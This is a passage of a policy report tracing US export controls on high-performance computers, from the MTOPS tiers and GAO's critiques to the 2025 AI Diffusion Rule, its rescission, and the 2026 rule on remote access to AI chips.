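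The computer industry had lobbied for the increase for months. Republican leaders in Congress supported it, as did Representative Christopher Cox, whose committee had warned about computer sales to China just over a month earlier. The industry's broader argument, as McLoughlin and Fergusson summarize it, was that the US military now depended on commercial technology and that export sales paid for the research behind it, so controls that pushed customers to foreign suppliers would eventually weaken the American lead. Opponents such as Senator Jon Kyl replied that the US should not arm countries that threatened it.

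The 1997 act required the president to send Congress a report justifying any change to the limits. Each report had to cover the foreign availability of the faster computers, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found that the 2000 reports concentrated on availability. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the August 2000 report mentioned only 22 and did not assess how any of them would affect US security.

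The Defense Department answered that it had given examples, and that military uses of computers were "almost ubiquitous." It was partly right about the number, because the 1998 study recorded the machines on which people had run each application, and some applications could probably have run on slower ones. But 47 of the 172 applications had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August change freed for civilian buyers. The study also warned that the government did not know which countries could make good use of such computers, while the president's report asserted that most could not.

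GAO had an even stronger case in 2002. The president's report had named ten companies that would sell 32-processor Itanium servers early that year. GAO contacted them in May and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability, because the industry had "made its case informally." Defense officials told GAO that the market and the limits of control, rather than military applications, had determined the new level.

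Little evidence suggested that the old limit was costing American companies much. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, six of them for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. But because the department refused so few applications, the license requirement was not stopping many sales.

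The State Department accepted several of GAO's criticisms but defended the conclusion, arguing that clusters could do the vast majority of the work. It noted that Los Alamos and Livermore were also moving to networks of smaller machines. GAO pointed out that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's needs, and asked how a limit above that level could protect the most strategically important machines. The State Department concluded instead that controls could protect little if uncontrolled computers could already do nearly everything.

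GAO was right that the administrations had not done the analysis the law required, and the 2002 increase was probably premature. But better analysis would not have solved the problem of clusters, which GAO had identified in 2000. The higher limit still made a practical difference, because countries that had struggled to run large clusters could now buy a single machine instead. A 2001 Energy Department study had found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers.

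The increase also left the US with a higher limit than its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose common control level was still 28,000 MTOPS. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make later agreements harder to reach. The Commerce Department replied that most members wanted to remove computer hardware from the control list, and that the US had resisted partly because its own law required a limit in MTOPS.

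### The replacement of MTOPS

By early 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration had said it would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware. Two advisory studies that year also recommended abandoning MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered controls on software more reliable. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that no single number could measure a system's performance and that the US should end the hardware controls.

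The Defense Science Board's alternative also had problems. Most officials and industry representatives who spoke to GAO believed that the software worth controlling was already secret or restricted, and that nobody could control the rest. Congress was also reluctant to give up the hardware limits. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions of the 1997 act.

The Wassenaar members agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), in December 2005, and the US adopted it on April 24, 2006. APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that scientific work depends on. Exporters take the peak rate in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) and multiply it by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others to get a figure in weighted teraflops (WT). In 2002 the State Department had dismissed a similar idea, saying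 that it shared the problems of MTOPS and that Wassenaar partners would not accept it.

The new limit for Tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A vector computer, with a weight of 0.9, reached it at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9), while an ordinary computer, with a weight of 0.3, could go up to 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The government concentrated on specialized machines and largely gave up controlling mass-market ones. Availability still influenced the limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cited Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress again did not fully meet the law's three requirements.

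Only Tiers 1 and 3 remained after the change of measure. Tier 2 had disappeared in 2001, and the 2006 rule dropped the label "Tier 4" because other parts of the regulations covered those countries. Bulgaria moved from Tier 3 to Tier 1 in June 2006. The license exception based on the tiers, renamed APP after the new measure, was still in use in 2016. The government raised the performance limits again that year, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records, and the president was still sending Congress the report that the 1997 act required.

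## How does the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule compare?

The AI Diffusion Rule grouped countries by risk, as the 1996 framework had, but it capped the total computing power that most countries could import, whereas the 1996 limits applied to each computer separately. A cap on the total would have dealt with clustering better, though it would still have needed regular revision. The rule was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

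### The January 2025 rule

The Biden administration issued the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on where the buyer and its parent company were headquartered. Training the most advanced AI models takes very large clusters of these chips, and the bureau wanted those clusters to stay in countries where it saw little risk of diversion or misuse.

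| Group | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No license needed for companies with headquarters in the group, if they certify that they will follow certain conditions |
| Middle group | All other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Mexico, Poland and Turkey | License needed; generally approve up to a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, then deny |
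| Arms-embargoed countries | About two dozen, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau | License needed; generally deny, including for their companies' subsidiaries abroad |

The law firm summary Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes these groups as three tiers.

The caps were in total processing performance (TPP), the rating that US rules use for AI chips. Like an MTOPS rating, it is a theoretical maximum. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calculates it by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, has a TPP of 4,800. Any chip at or above that level needed a license under the rule, as did some slower chips with high performance for their area.

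Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI models, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the national cap of 790 million TPP was equal to about 50,000 H100s.

A country in the middle group could import far more than that. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and the bureau counted only licensed chips toward the cap. The US could also double the cap for a country whose government gave security assurances.

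Data center operators could apply for approval as "validated end users." Their chips did not count toward the national cap either, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. An approved company from the US or an allied country could build data centers in the middle group, but it could put no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the US and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. Approved American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

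Companies from the middle group could seek a second kind of approval, which gave each company a separate limit for every country in which it operated. The limit started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and was set to rise to 5.06 billion, or about 320,000 H100s, in 2027. By then, each approved company's limit per country would have been more than six times the default national cap.

The rule's preamble does not mention the 1996 tiers or MTOPS. It describes the limits on large clusters as a "logical extension" of the AI chip controls that the US began in October 2022. The four-tier framework therefore seems to be a precedent in design only, with no evidence that it influenced the new rule.

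### How the two designs differ

The 1996 framework limited the performance of each computer but not the number exported. A civilian buyer in China could import any number of 6,000 MTOPS machines without an individual license. The 2025 rule counted every licensed chip against a national total, so the US government could also limit how much computing power a country accumulated.

The 2025 rule also added license requirements, whereas the 1996 rule had removed them for most sales. Before the 2025 rule, the US required licenses for advanced AI chips mainly when the buyer was in China or another country of concern, or belonged to a company based in one. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the new system as a way to streamline both large and small orders. That was a fair description for some buyers who already needed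 licenses, but a company in Brazil that hadn't needed a license before now had to get one or qualify for an exception.

In 1996, officials assigned countries to tiers using six criteria, including weapons programs, nonproliferation agreements and licensing history. The 2025 rule used two criteria for its allied group: whether the government had taken measures to prevent diversion, and whether local companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The bottom group came from an existing list of arms-embargoed countries, and all other countries were placed in the middle group.

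The 2025 rule moved South Korea and Taiwan from Tier 2 into the group of closest allies and dropped Mexico and Turkey from that group. India and Israel were no longer grouped with China and Russia. Every country in the middle group had the same default cap, so India would have had the same allowance as Iceland.

Under the 1996 rule, exporters had to work out whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military. The 2025 rule made the distinction less important by generally refusing exports to both. Officials would have reviewed license applications, each with a purchase order, and approved larger data centers in advance if they met standards for cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. A company's headquarters is usually easier to identify than its military ties, but buyers can hide who owns them. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

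Small orders still relied on the buyer's word. The exporter only had to get a signed statement from the buyer that it had not exceeded its annual limit, and send the government a copy within 30 days of the shipment. But this exception did not cover sales through distributors. That exclusion would have closed one of the gaps the GAO found in the 1990s, when some exporters listed dealers as end users.

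The 2025 rule also had a clearer plan for updating its limits. The Clinton administration kept its limits unchanged for three and a half years and then raised them in large jumps. The Diffusion Rule listed the approved companies' limits for the next three years. The bureau set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It fixed the national cap through 2027 and planned annual reviews to set later caps.

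Unlike the MTOPS limits, one part of the rule would have updated automatically. The rule controlled the weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted any closed model less capable than the best model whose weights were already public. As public models improved, the capability level at which the control applied would have risen.

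### Which causes of threshold erosion carry over

The limit on individual AI chips has begun to cover ordinary processors, as the MTOPS limits did. CSET analyzed more than 900 chip products and found that a few general-purpose processors (CPUs) already exceeded the limits for sales to China, although the government probably never meant to control them. Three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full license, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors might need an expedited one.

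CPUs had crossed the limits because manufacturers had added units for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI, so that a CPU could run AI models without a separate chip. CSET expected more CPUs to cross the limits as this continued. But the CPUs that had already crossed them were data center products, most of which reached volume production only in 2024. The problem was much smaller than in 1999, when the government expected a single PC chip to exceed its notification level within months.

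Manufacturers can also design chips to fall just below a limit. After the controls of October 2022, Nvidia disabled some connections and computing cores to make slower chips for China, including the A800 and H800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the bureau changed the technical parameters a year later. The bureau also required companies to give notice before exporting certain chips just below the limit, and exempted chips for consumer uses. The government tightened its controls in response to these new products, whereas between 1996 and 2002 it only ever raised the MTOPS limits.

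A cap on the total deals with clustering much better than a limit on each computer. Fifty thousand licensed H100s would have used up a country's allowance whether they were in one data center or fifty. The cap's main weakness was that it didn't count chips below the per-chip limit. A buyer could still have linked those, but would have needed more than three chips rated just under 4,800 TPP to match one H100. The extra chips, electricity and networking would probably have made this workaround expensive.

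Faster chips affect a cap on total computing power differently from a limit on single machines. If a new chip is four times as fast as the H100, a cap of 790 million TPP allows 12,500 of them instead of 50,000 H100s. The country has the same computing power, but it falls behind if leading AI developers keep building larger clusters. The bureau expected this growth, so it raised the approved companies' limits eightfold over three years. The national cap had no such increases, so the countries under it would probably have pressed for a higher one well before 2027.

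A fixed total can also become too loose. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the same number of chips can do more each year. Neither TPP nor MTOPS reflects improvements in software.

### The argument from MTOPS

In *H200*, technology policy researcher James Lewis argues against controls on AI chips, citing experience with the MTOPS limits. He recalls that buyers got around those limits by combining slower chips, that the government had to keep updating them to match foreign availability, and that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Lewis expects controls now to have a similar result, strengthening China's chip and AI industries.

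The record supports Lewis on clustering, though that objection applies much better to limits on single chips than to national caps. Lewis is also right that the government had to keep raising the limits, but this was mainly because American manufacturers released new products, not because of foreign competition.

The claim about China's industry is harder to judge because Lewis gives no evidence that separates the effect of the controls from China's other reasons for wanting its own chips. The old controls also denied China very little, since the Commerce Department approved nearly every application in 2001. They could still have had an effect if Chinese buyers feared stricter rules later. CSET likewise warns that Chinese companies may switch to domestic CPUs before the US cuts them off.

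*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) argues instead that AI chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the lithography machines that TSMC needs to make them. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use a lot of space and electricity.

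US law adds to this advantage. The US claims jurisdiction over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and the 2025 rule extended that claim to every destination. In 1996 the US depended much more on Japan and other suppliers choosing to follow similar rules.

The two sides disagree mainly about how long the concentration will last. If China cannot make comparable chips in large numbers, the US and a few allies can restrict supply as they could not with the PCs and servers of the 1990s. If the controls speed up Chinese production, as Lewis expects, they could weaken the advantage they depend on. Concentration also does little to prevent diversion once a chip has left the factory, or to stop a foreign company from renting chips it is not allowed to buy.

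### From non-enforcement to rescission

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and issue a replacement later. It told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

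The administration then relaxed its policy on sales to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee. In a rule the following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) ended the presumption of denial for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials would decide these applications case by case, under conditions meant partly to keep China from surpassing the United States in advanced computing.

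The new level was more than four times the 4,800 TPP at which any chip counted as advanced. Unlike the MTOPS increases, it did not free any sales from the license requirement. The limit on memory bandwidth also covered how quickly a processor can fetch its data, which MTOPS largely did not measure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule removed the worldwide license requirement and confirmed that the government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two parts survived: an exception for companies that make or store the chips, and the worldwide claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

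The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never before seen a bureau rule that the bureau did not write.

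The rule set license requirements for selected countries rather than placing every country in a group. It restored earlier requirements for countries of concern and added five countries where the bureau saw a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter reports the sales. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials.

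The rule also covers remote access, which lets a Chinese company use chips in Malaysia without importing them. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The total includes access through linked data centers, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among them. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online stores.

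A data center that begins to provide such access after receiving its chips also needs a license. Those that were already providing it have 90 days from November 19 to get one. The MTOPS rules had no comparable way to regulate owners who linked their computers after delivery.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, EconoTimes reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), Garekar wrote that Singapore was still assessing the effects and that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom.

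The new limit could become outdated, much as the MTOPS limits did. If chips were four times as fast as the H100, 190 of them would reach 12 million TPP, and customers with fairly ordinary needs might exceed that. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the government adds up the computing power of linked data centers. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.
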